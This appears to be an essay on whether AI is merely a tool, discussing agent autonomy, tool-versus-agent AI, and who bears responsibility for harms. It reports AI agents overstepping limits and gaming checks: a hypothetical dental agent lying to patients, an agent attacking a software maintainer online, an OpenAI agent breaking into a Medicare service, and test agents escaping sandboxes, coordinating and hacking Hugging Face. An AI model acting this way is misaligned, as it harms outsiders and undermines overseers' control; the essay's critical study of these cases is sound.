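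Sacasas takes the idea from two twentieth-century critics. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan called the belief that only a medium's use matters "the numb stance of the technological idiot". He compared a medium's content to the meat that a burglar brings to distract a watchdog. In his view, television changes how people perceive things while they argue about what is on it. The Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich came to think late in life that the world had passed from an age of tools to an age of systems around the middle of the century. Sacasas explains the difference by saying that a person can stand over a tool but not outside a system. Illich wanted to study how tools affect people's perception rather than what people can do with them.

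Sacasas therefore has little hope for courses that teach people to use AI wisely. He recommends training perception itself through a discipline that he and Illich call asceticism.

The experiments on X and on persuasion don't prove him right, because they measured people's opinions, and McLuhan, in a passage that Sacasas quotes, denied that technology has its effects at the level of opinions. They also count against McLuhan's claim that a medium's content matters about as much as the stencilling on the case of an atomic bomb. On X the algorithm promoted conservative posts and opinions moved to the right, which suggests that content mattered a good deal.

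Sacasas's evidence is thin, and he calls some of it anecdotal. A reader at a company with 600,000 employees told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist said over lunch that he could feel his judgment shifting. Sacasas also mentions two recent studies, but only through another writer's discussion of them. If careful users change without noticing, a user who reports no change also fits the theory, so asking users cannot settle whether AI changes them.

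Researchers can test the claim by taking the system away. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. Working without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in about 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in about 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed. Still, this kind of evidence is needed to support Sacasas's argument, because it concerns what people can do after they stop using the system.

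People also resist these systems more than the word "environment" suggests. Users' complaints got the flattering version of ChatGPT withdrawn within days. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed had rejected the setting X preferred, and anyone can close an account. Gauthier and colleagues recall that people paid by researchers to leave Facebook in 2018 became less polarised in their political views. This shows that people can leave, and that Facebook had been affecting them.

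Sacasas's argument is stronger where people can't escape AI's effects by not using it. A teacher who never touches a chatbot still has to decide whether her pupils wrote their own essays, and a job applicant who writes his own letters competes with people who generate fifty in an afternoon. This version of the claim doesn't depend on a theory of perception, and plenty of ordinary evidence supports it.

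### Models that run on the user's own computer

Not every AI system stays under its maker's control. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numerical settings that training produces, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can download them and run the model at home. The company then cannot read users' conversations, change the model's instructions or withdraw the model. In these ways a downloaded model is more like Zittrain's toaster than like ChatGPT.

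Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued in a reply to Zittrain, *The Problem Is Software Controlled By Its Developer*, that a program on somebody's own computer can still be under its developer's control if it updates itself automatically or if the owner can't change it. Running a model on his own computer makes a user as independent as a hammer's owner only if he can also decide which program runs it, what instructions it receives and when to replace it.

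Running a model at home does much less to protect its user from influence. The company that trained it chose the reward signals, and those choices shaped the weights. A downloaded model can produce 300-word messages full of confident claims as easily as a hosted one. If it flatters its user, he can tell it to stop or look for a different model, but only if he notices the flattery. The company cannot replace his copy remotely the way OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o.

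## Systems that choose their own steps

Most software follows a method that somebody wrote down. A payroll program multiplies hours by rates, subtracts tax and prints a payslip, in the order a programmer chose. If the payslip is wrong, either the programmer made a mistake or a clerk typed in the wrong hours. People who say that a tool does what its user makes it do are usually thinking of software like this.

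People give an AI agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps. A short program sends the goal to a language model, along with a list of actions the model may request, such as searching the web or sending an email. The model requests an action, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or the time runs out. The same goal may produce a different sequence of steps each time it is run.

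Some ordinary software also chooses its method. A librarian who asks a database for every book published in 1950 doesn't say how to search. The program picks one of several ways, and she never finds out which. She has no reason to care, because they all produce the same list without changing the catalogue. The choice matters much more when the methods affect other people differently.

### Filling eight appointments

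Suppose that the manager of a dental practice has eight cancelled appointments to fill by five o'clock. Her old software sends a fixed text message to people on the waiting list, in order, and usually fills five of them. This time she gives an AI agent access to the patient records and the messaging system, and tells it to fill all eight. Its afternoon might go like this:

1. It sends the usual message to the waiting list, and five people accept.
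2. With three appointments left at three o'clock, it searches the records for other patients who live nearby.
3. It texts some who had asked the practice not to contact them, because their numbers are still in the records. One accepts.
4. It tells several more that the dentist would like to discuss their last X-ray. Two accept.
5. It reports that all eight appointments are full.

The report is true, and the manager has what she asked for. She didn't ask the agent to lie about an X-ray, and she may never find out that it did. The two patients spent the night worrying, and they don't know that it was because of an empty slot in the diary.

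The goal covered only appointments, so it didn't rule out these steps. If an agent picks the plan most likely to fill all eight appointments, frightening a patient counts against a plan only if it makes the patient less likely to come, and here it makes the patient more likely to come. A language model doesn't explicitly calculate these probabilities, but training that rewards only finished tasks pushes it toward the same choices. The manager can forbid lying and texting people who have opted out, but she can't forbid steps she hasn't thought of.

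A human receptionist would not need such a list, because she knows what her manager would object to. Today's language models have learned much of this from human writing. If asked whether a dentist may frighten patients into keeping an appointment, a chatbot will almost certainly say no. The old fear of a machine too literal-minded to understand its instructions therefore doesn't fit current systems well. It is less clear whether a system will still avoid objectionable actions when it has no honest way left to complete its task.

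### The argument over tool AI

One solution is to let the system plan and leave the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

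Karnofsky's main example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can ask for another or ignore them all. Karnofsky distinguished tools like this from agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He thought most software could work either way. For example, IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could simply have listed its best answers with a score beside each.

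At the dental practice, a tool of this kind would have shown the manager the message about the X-ray before anyone received it. She would have deleted it and lost perhaps ten seconds.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, doubted that people could check advice on harder problems as easily as they check a route. A driver can judge a route because he understands roads and mostly wants to arrive soon. A plan for a new drug might have thousands of consequences, and the system would have to identify the ones people care about in order to mention them. If the summary leaves out a disastrous step, having a person carry out the plan doesn't make that person safer.

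The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that economic pressure favours agents even if tools are safer. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm whose system acts by itself will tend to beat one whose system waits for approval. Branwen also expected agents to become more capable, because a system that can choose which experiment to run or which page to read next can learn more than one limited to what people give it.

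The market has developed as Branwen predicted. ChatGPT could only write replies when OpenAI launched it in 2022. OpenAI now trains and sells systems in which agents delegate work to other agents. A hobbyist can use a free program called OpenClaw to give a language model its own accounts and a standing task. Turning a model that answers questions into an agent takes little more than the loop described above. Even Karnofsky's example has a successor of sorts, since Google's parent company also runs Waymo, whose taxis choose a route and then drive it.

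Karnofsky was right that advice-only systems can be useful, and millions of drivers use navigation apps every day. Branwen's argument also allows for governments to resist the commercial pressure toward systems that act on their own. Pharmacies could sell more antibiotics without prescriptions, but many countries legally require customers to see a doctor first.

Two proposals from 2025 are meant to keep some of the safety of Karnofsky's tools while accepting that agents will remain. Anthony Aguirre, who expanded his essay on Tool AI that March, finds a self-driving taxi acceptable because, though autonomous, it can do little except drive. He would use liability and limits on computing power to change what companies find profitable.

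Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions with probabilities, along with a measure of its uncertainty. The system would have no goals in the world. Among other uses, it could estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Companies could add this check to the agents they already use, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as harm. A check for stolen passwords would have let the X-ray message through.

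### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small change to make it faster, and Shambaugh turned it down. Willison (2026), a programmer, reports that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of gatekeeping and complained that he had rejected the code only because he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

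In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

Several days later, someone who claimed to run the agent came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh published, this person said the agent's instructions were to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about the work, and that they included nothing about attacking anyone.

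The operator gave the agent a lot of freedom, though. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. Nobody reviewed the blog post before it went up. After the agent mentioned the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" but left it running for another six days.

The agent also had a "soul document", a plain-English file about its character. It described the agent as a programming god and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

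If all this is true, the agent chose whom to target, what to research, what accusations to make and whether to publish. But nobody has confirmed it. One sentence in the operator's statement reads as an admission of having told the agent what to say, probably because a "not" is missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post or prompted it by hand. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. However, the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time, and there are no full logs. 404 Media advises caution more generally, because people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

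Shambaugh thinks the answer makes little practical difference, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is fair from the point of view of the person attacked, but the answer matters a great deal to the claim about control. If the operator ordered the post, the agent did what its user made it do, and the case is similar to a poison-pen letter.

Even on the 75% reading, some kind of quarrel was fairly predictable, because the operator gave the agent a public blog and a file full of advice about standing its ground, then stopped supervising it.

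### The Medicare statistics

In June 2026, an ordinary research task led an OpenAI agent into a government website. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model to find and interpret public information. According to the company's statement, one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reprints much of that statement. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

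After having trouble getting the figures, the model took unauthorised steps that opened non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anybody's medical records. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the site had kept refusing the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

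People asked the system a routine question about skin medicines, and the system chose the break-in. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models used the websites in unauthorised ways. An intention to stick to published statistics limits a model only if its training, its instructions or some barrier puts it into effect.

Both sides failed to prevent the incident, or at least to notice it. OpenAI ran the model without the full safeguards of its public products and let it reach live websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that the company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed the agency on 10 September at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The email reported no evidence of access to credentials,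 but OpenAI's later apology listed them among what the model had retrieved.

The agency was running an old system with a weakness and had not detected the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* describes a parliamentary hearing at which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He agreed that the agency might never have found out without the company's email.

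Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the intrusion as accidental. But OpenAI has no obvious motive to steal aggregate health statistics, and even an accidental intrusion is embarrassing for it. A human researcher who couldn't find a figure on skin medicines would probably have emailed the department or chosen another topic.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

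In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to the tasks.

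This case differs from the Medicare one because OpenAI had told these agents to hack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that it had also made the models less likely to refuse such requests, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Andrew Ferguson read the audit trails as showing that systems described as out of control had carried out instructions. His reading fits the hacking here but not the choice of victim, since no task named Hugging Face as a target.

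The agents also found ways to work together, although most were supposed to work alone. They left messages for one another on an internal service they used to install software. An independent review by the research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

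The difficulty of the tasks seems to have mattered here too. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. OpenAI also found that agents using an unusually large amount of computation did most of the damage. An agent that stopped working on an impossible task after an hour would have scored zero on it without harming anyone.

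Most of the agents had already got the hidden answer by cheating. But some had read a public description of the test, which said that it also checked whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so they continued the attack to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra effort added nothing to their scores. Nobody could have predicted this behaviour from OpenAI's scoring rules without also knowing what the agents had read about the test.

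OpenAI published some of the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked. One agent wrote that the task did not cover Hugging Face and that it should not do unauthorised harm there, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and carried on. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The models could evidently recognise the boundary, but only some of them acted on that knowledge.

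People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the company rebuilt the service the agents had misused and restarted the tests. It had software that could read the models' written reasoning and raise an alarm, but didn't run it on this evaluation.

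OpenAI concludes that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". This accurately describes the attack on Hugging Face, but it would mislead as a description of the whole episode, because people chose a hacking test, weakened the refusals and let the runs continue after a warning.

### Goals without desires

Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can accept all of this and reply that the agents wanted nothing. A program can pursue a goal without a will or desires, just as a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without feeling cold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed in 1971 that the best way to play against a chess computer is to treat it as though it wanted to win, because this helps a player predict its moves, whatever is going on inside it.

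Training can explain much of what the agents did. OpenAI recalls an earlier program that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets over and over for points, without finishing the race. When OpenAI reviewed a training run for the main model in the Hugging Face attack, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common and that the training had reinforced them. This explanation doesn't assume that the model wanted a high score.

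The exclamations in the agents' reasoning also don't show that they felt anything. One agent wrote "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH" when it found login details that worked. A model that has learned from the writing of excited programmers could produce that phrase whether or not it felt excited.

The reply is therefore a good answer to Harari's talk of a will to survive, but it does not show that a system does what its user makes it do. Unlike a hammer, a program can keep going when it meets an obstacle, even if it has no desires. A human burglar may give up because he is tired, bored or afraid of prison, but a program without feelings has none of those reasons to stop. Unless somebody gives it a limit or trains it to stop, it can keep trying for as long as the computers run.

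The absence of desires helps people decide what to do, because there is no point in punishing such a system or appealing to its loyalty. OpenAI responded by starting to reward models for recognising a broken task and for stopping safely or asking for clarification, which is closer to redesigning a machine than to disciplining an employee.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best case that people can keep agents under control. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human direction. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think doing so will require neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

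Their argument does not depend on AI systems being passive. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A capable system cannot empty a bank account without the password. Engineers have long limited what programs can reach, logged what they do, and built in ways to shut them off. People can supervise a system in many ways without approving every step.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be careful out of self-interest. Before a firm lets a system make important decisions, it will want to see that the system works reliably on less important ones. An agent that ignored obvious limits would fail these early trials and lose its buyers. They therefore expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

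The Hugging Face case supports much of this. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise the surrounding systems during the test, and found that the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. OpenAI also calculated that its monitoring software, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company produced these figures itself, after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that ordinary precautions would have made a large difference.

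Serious failures also seem to be rare compared with the number of runs. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. But looking for rare failures afterwards is expensive. Information Age reports that the review was using about 7,000 specialised processors and costing more than US$500,000 a day.

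The three cases fit less well with the idea that early trials will filter out unsafe systems. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents happened during training and testing, before any customer had bought the models and while OpenAI was still finding out what they would do. A trial protects outsiders only if the system cannot reach them during the trial.

Incentives did not make OpenAI careful enough either. It had strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into another company, and it already owned the monitoring software. It now requires that monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, and it expects staff to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this normal engineering, in which people learn from accidents.

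An individual who runs an agent at home has no security team and may have no customers to lose. Matplotlib's maintainers could refuse the agent's code but couldn't switch the agent off. When Shambaugh wanted it shut down, he had to ask an operator whose name he didn't know.

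## Who is responsible, and how the word "tool" changes blame

Punishing an AI agent would achieve very little, because it has no money to pay damages and, as far as anyone knows, imprisonment would not bother it. So the fourth claim implied by "just a tool", that only people answer for what AI does, looks safer than the other three. But it doesn't identify which people are responsible, and someone who has lost money or a job because of a system needs to know that.

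### Why machines can't answer for anything

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended the claim that AI is just a tool in her 2010 paper "Robots Should Be Slaves". By the title, she meant that people own robots and set their goals, either by programming them or by deciding how they will learn. She later regretted it, because readers can't separate the word "slaves" from the history of human slavery. Bryson feared that people who treat a robot as a person will give it care that humans need more, and will blame it for its owners' decisions. Her argument doesn't require robots to be simple. She thought that if engineers could ever build a robot that deserved moral concern, they should choose not to.

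Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give a more basic reason. Blame and punishment make sense only if they can affect whoever receives them. That requires the ability to suffer, which today's machines lack. The ability to suffer isn't enough to make something responsible, since a dog can suffer and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. They leave open whether machines might one day be able to suffer.

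Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on feelings, using Christian List and Philip Pettit's three conditions for when a group such as a company can be responsible. The agent must face a choice between better and worse, be able to judge which is which, and have enough control to act on that judgment. A language model choosing between two replies might meet the first two conditions, but a system that can represent a moral judgment may still be unable to act on it. The OpenAI agent that objected to harming Hugging Face, but carried on when another agent told it to, may have lacked that control. But a person who did the same would be weak-willed, and we would blame him, so the case doesn't settle the matter.

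In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities brought together experts, including Bryson, to write principles of robotics. The first of the five principles describes robots as "multi-use tools", and the second says that "humans, not robots, are responsible agents". The other three say that makers should treat robots as products that have to be safe, that they should not design them to deceive vulnerable users, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The experts suggested a register like the one for cars, which would have given Scott Shambaugh the name he was looking for. In these principles, the tool framing adds duties for makers instead of moving all the attention to users.

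The philosopher Deborah Johnson accepted in 2006 that computers are not moral agents, because they don't form intentions to act, but she denied that they are neutral. Designers build a program to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users supply the inputs, so the result reflects the intentions of both. If a ticket machine refuses to sell a child's fare after nine in the evening, it is carrying out a decision that somebody made, perhaps years ago.

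Johnson's account is harder to apply to trained systems. In the invented case of the dental practice, nobody at any company intended the agent to lie about an X-ray. The developers did intend to train a model that finishes its tasks, and they may have been careless about how it would do so. They can still be responsible, but for carelessness rather than for a purpose they built into the machine.

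### "The system decided"

In October 2018 Christie's sold the portrait *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. It advertised the picture as "not the product of a human mind". *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists some of the humans involved. Obvious, a Paris collective, chose, printed and marketed the image. It received all the money, though the training pictures were by Renaissance masters and the collective apparently used lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who had built on methods invented by several researchers.

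Crediting the picture to the algorithm raised its price and left out people who had a claim to some of the credit. Talking this way can also leave out people who deserve blame. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls this "responsibility laundering" and worries that giving AI agents even limited personhood would make the excuse official.

"The system decided" can be true, as it was of the agents that picked Hugging Face as a target. It becomes an excuse only when the listener concludes that no person did anything wrong. If a farmer truthfully says that a dog attacked a lamb, people will still want to know who left the gate open. They are less likely to ask that kind of question about software when it is described as autonomous, partly because the settings that determine what an agent may do aren't visible the way a gate is.

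### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that there may be nobody to blame for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. With an ordinary machine, he thought, it is clear who is responsible. The manufacturer says what the machine will do, and is responsible if it does something else. An operator who ignores the instructions is responsible for the consequences. But a manufacturer can't say what a machine will do in a year if it keeps learning after it is sold. Sony's robot dog AIBO, which Lauwaert and Oimann mention, could adapt its walk to its owner's house. Suppose such a dog learns a fast route across the landing and trips a visitor at the top of the stairs. The manufacturer has never seen the landing, and the owner didn't teach the dog the route.

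Matthias's argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold a person morally responsible for a harm only if he had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some learning machines cause harms that nobody could control or foresee.
3. The machine can't be morally responsible either.
4. So it isn't fair to hold anyone responsible for those harms.

In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft might choose its own targets, or to blame the commanding officer for a choice he didn't make. He also thought that punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Because he believed that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for each death, he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

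The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Bryson and Johnson would both accept the third premise. Someone can therefore consistently believe both that AI is a mere tool with no moral standing and that nobody is to blame for what it does, since the claim that only people can answer is one of the steps towards the responsibility gap.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

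The second premise is the weakest, because "foresee" can mean two things. A man who releases a tiger in a park can't foresee whom it will bite, but he can foresee that it may well bite someone. We blame him for releasing it, even if he can't control it afterwards. Similarly, perhaps nobody at OpenAI foresaw an attack on Hugging Face, but staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier.

An officer who fires a long-range gun accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, so perhaps he also accepts the risk of sending up an aircraft that picks its own targets. Sparrow considered this argument and answered that the more the aircraft really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. That would be true if we blamed him for choosing the target, but the aircraft's independence makes his decision to send it up worse if he knew it might bomb anyone.

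Having many users also makes harms easier to foresee. A company with a billion users can't say whom a one-in-100,000 fault will harm, and each case might look like bad luck, but it can expect thousands of victims and has decided to go ahead anyway.

Sometimes there may still be nobody to blame. Suppose a hospital carefully tests software that finds lung cancer more reliably than its radiologists do, and has a doctor check the results. The software and the doctor both miss a tumour in an unusual scan, even though everyone behaved well. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. The hospital case supports the second point, since patients also die under careful surgeons, and we don't think somebody must always be at fault.

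### Many hands, and kinds of responsibility

When people say "nobody is responsible", they often mean that too many people are. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, and nobody checked. The captain had no warning light for the doors, although other captains had asked the company for one. Lauwaert and Oimann use the ferry to explain what philosophers call the problem of many hands. It was hard to say how much each person had contributed, but several were plainly at fault.

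AI systems involve even more people, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* concludes that the "old search for a culprit loses relevance". That conclusion suits the people at fault, but each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people become involved. If two men push a car off a cliff together, neither can excuse himself by saying he did only half of it.

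Sometimes a person is to blame but you can't find out who. This is easy to confuse with both the gap and the problem of many hands, but it is a third situation. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum after the person who dropped it has gone. Shambaugh was in this position. He needed to identify the person responsible, which didn't require a new theory of responsibility.

Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish causal, moral and role responsibility. Suppose a scientist drops a tube of deadly poison because a fly gets in her eye. She is causally responsible for the deaths that follow, but we wouldn't condemn her morally as we would if she had dropped it on purpose. She also has role responsibility, which covers the duties of her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Matthias's argument concerns only moral responsibility, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't release developers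 from their duties. Lauwaert and Oimann think that people who build unpredictable systems must consider possible harms more carefully than other engineers do.

*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, a 2022 article, goes further and suggests that gaps seem to appear only when we oversimplify such situations and treat AI tools as though they were agents. The point about oversimplifying is persuasive. A father whose small daughter breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, yet he should apologise and pay for the glass. But Sparrow's argument requires only that the aircraft selects targets in ways that people can't predict, which a machine could do without having any moral status.

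We may want a responsible person to feel responsible, as well as to have control and knowledge. *Find the Gap* discusses artists who type a request into an image generator and pick one of the results. They know what they asked for and decide what happens to the picture, so they meet the usual conditions for responsibility. Yet some of them do not feel responsible. They shrug when critics accuse them of exploiting other artists' work, although they would be ashamed if someone caught them copying a colleague's picture by hand.

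Johnson returned to the subject in 2015 and argued that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on what people decide, not on how complex the technology becomes. An army can refuse to use an aircraft until a named officer agrees to answer for whatever it does. That would close the gap in one sense, but would be a bad arrangement if the officer couldn't influence what the aircraft did.

### The moral crumple zone

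In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that officer's position, someone who has little control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand at that height because the automation normally did it. The stall warning also stopped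 when the measured speed dropped too low, so it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. One operator testified that she had got used to ignoring the machine's error messages because there were so many, they were cryptic, and most had nothing to do with patients' safety. The causes also included software errors, poor testing and an exaggerated belief in the machine's reliability. An investigator who looked only at the last few seconds would have missed these and blamed a careless operator.

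Saying "it matters how you use it" leads people to blame whoever was nearest the machine. If the machine is like a hammer, a bad result must be that person's fault. The Post Office treated subpostmasters this way for years. Those who warn about responsibility laundering are afraid that people will escape blame by shifting it to the machine, and Elish shows that the wrong person can also be blamed. The warning to "hold people responsible" doesn't prevent this, since blaming the pilots and the subpostmasters was also a way of holding people responsible.

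### Sixteen workers

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who regularly used systems that recommend or make decisions. Each interview took place at work and lasted about 90 minutes.

The six doctors kept the final say, and a radiologist told the researchers that the AI stayed in the background. The five bank employees had to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only apologize to the other. Two branch managers knew of customers who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. From experience, the managers believed such people deserved another look, but the software gave them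 hardly any way to say so.

Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". The worker has to account for a decision that the system has the authority to make.

The other five worked with systems that directed work, such as scheduling software at a restaurant chain. Workers could often depart from what the system recommended, but doing so had a downside. A recruiting director said that after a recommendation appears, any other choice "feels like the decision that needs defending". This is a problem for companies that promise to keep a human in charge of every decision, because that person may be able to override the system but have good reasons never to do it.

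The study is small, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate the effect of the system's role from that of the industry. All the people who had to explain decisions they hadn't made worked in finance, so the trouble may lie partly in how banks treat their staff. The researchers didn't interview customers, designers or the executives who bought the systems. The interviews took place no later than 2024, when the team published another part of the same sessions, so they predate most of today's AI agents.

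These workers described milder consequences than those in Elish's cases. They had to explain and apologise, and the paper doesn't report that anyone lost a job or paid a fine because of the software. But they were already the ones who would be blamed if a customer complained to a newspaper. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) cites a longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology that also found workers defending AI decisions they hadn't made.

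### What changing the words does

If blame moves so easily, the words used for a system might move it. Epstein and colleagues tested this with stories based on the sale of *Edmond de Belamy*. About 320 people read how a picture was made, in a story that described the AI either as a human artist's tool or as an artist itself, with human-like qualities. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and brought a fine. Participants rated how responsible the AI and several humans were, and divided $400,000 of prize money or fines among the humans.

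Readers of the agent version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist. They also assigned the technologist a larger share of the money, whether it was a prize or a fine, and the artist a smaller one. Readers of both versions still considered the artist the most responsible human.

People blamed the artist, who is the user here, more when the AI was called a tool, and blamed the person who had built the algorithm more when it was called an agent. This complicates the usual warning that calling AI an agent helps its makers avoid blame. On this evidence, a technology company that wanted to avoid fines would do better to call its product a tool.

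We shouldn't attribute all of this to a single word, because the two stories described the AI differently throughout. Participants also had to divide a fixed sum among the humans, so any money the artist didn't receive went to someone else. And people may judge a disputed portrait differently from an injury.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current chatbots or agents. The closest recent work is by Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. It isn't a replication, because they changed what the AI did as well as how they described it. In their stories, an AI system hacks into bank accounts. British and American participants rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100:

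| What happens in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells a human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

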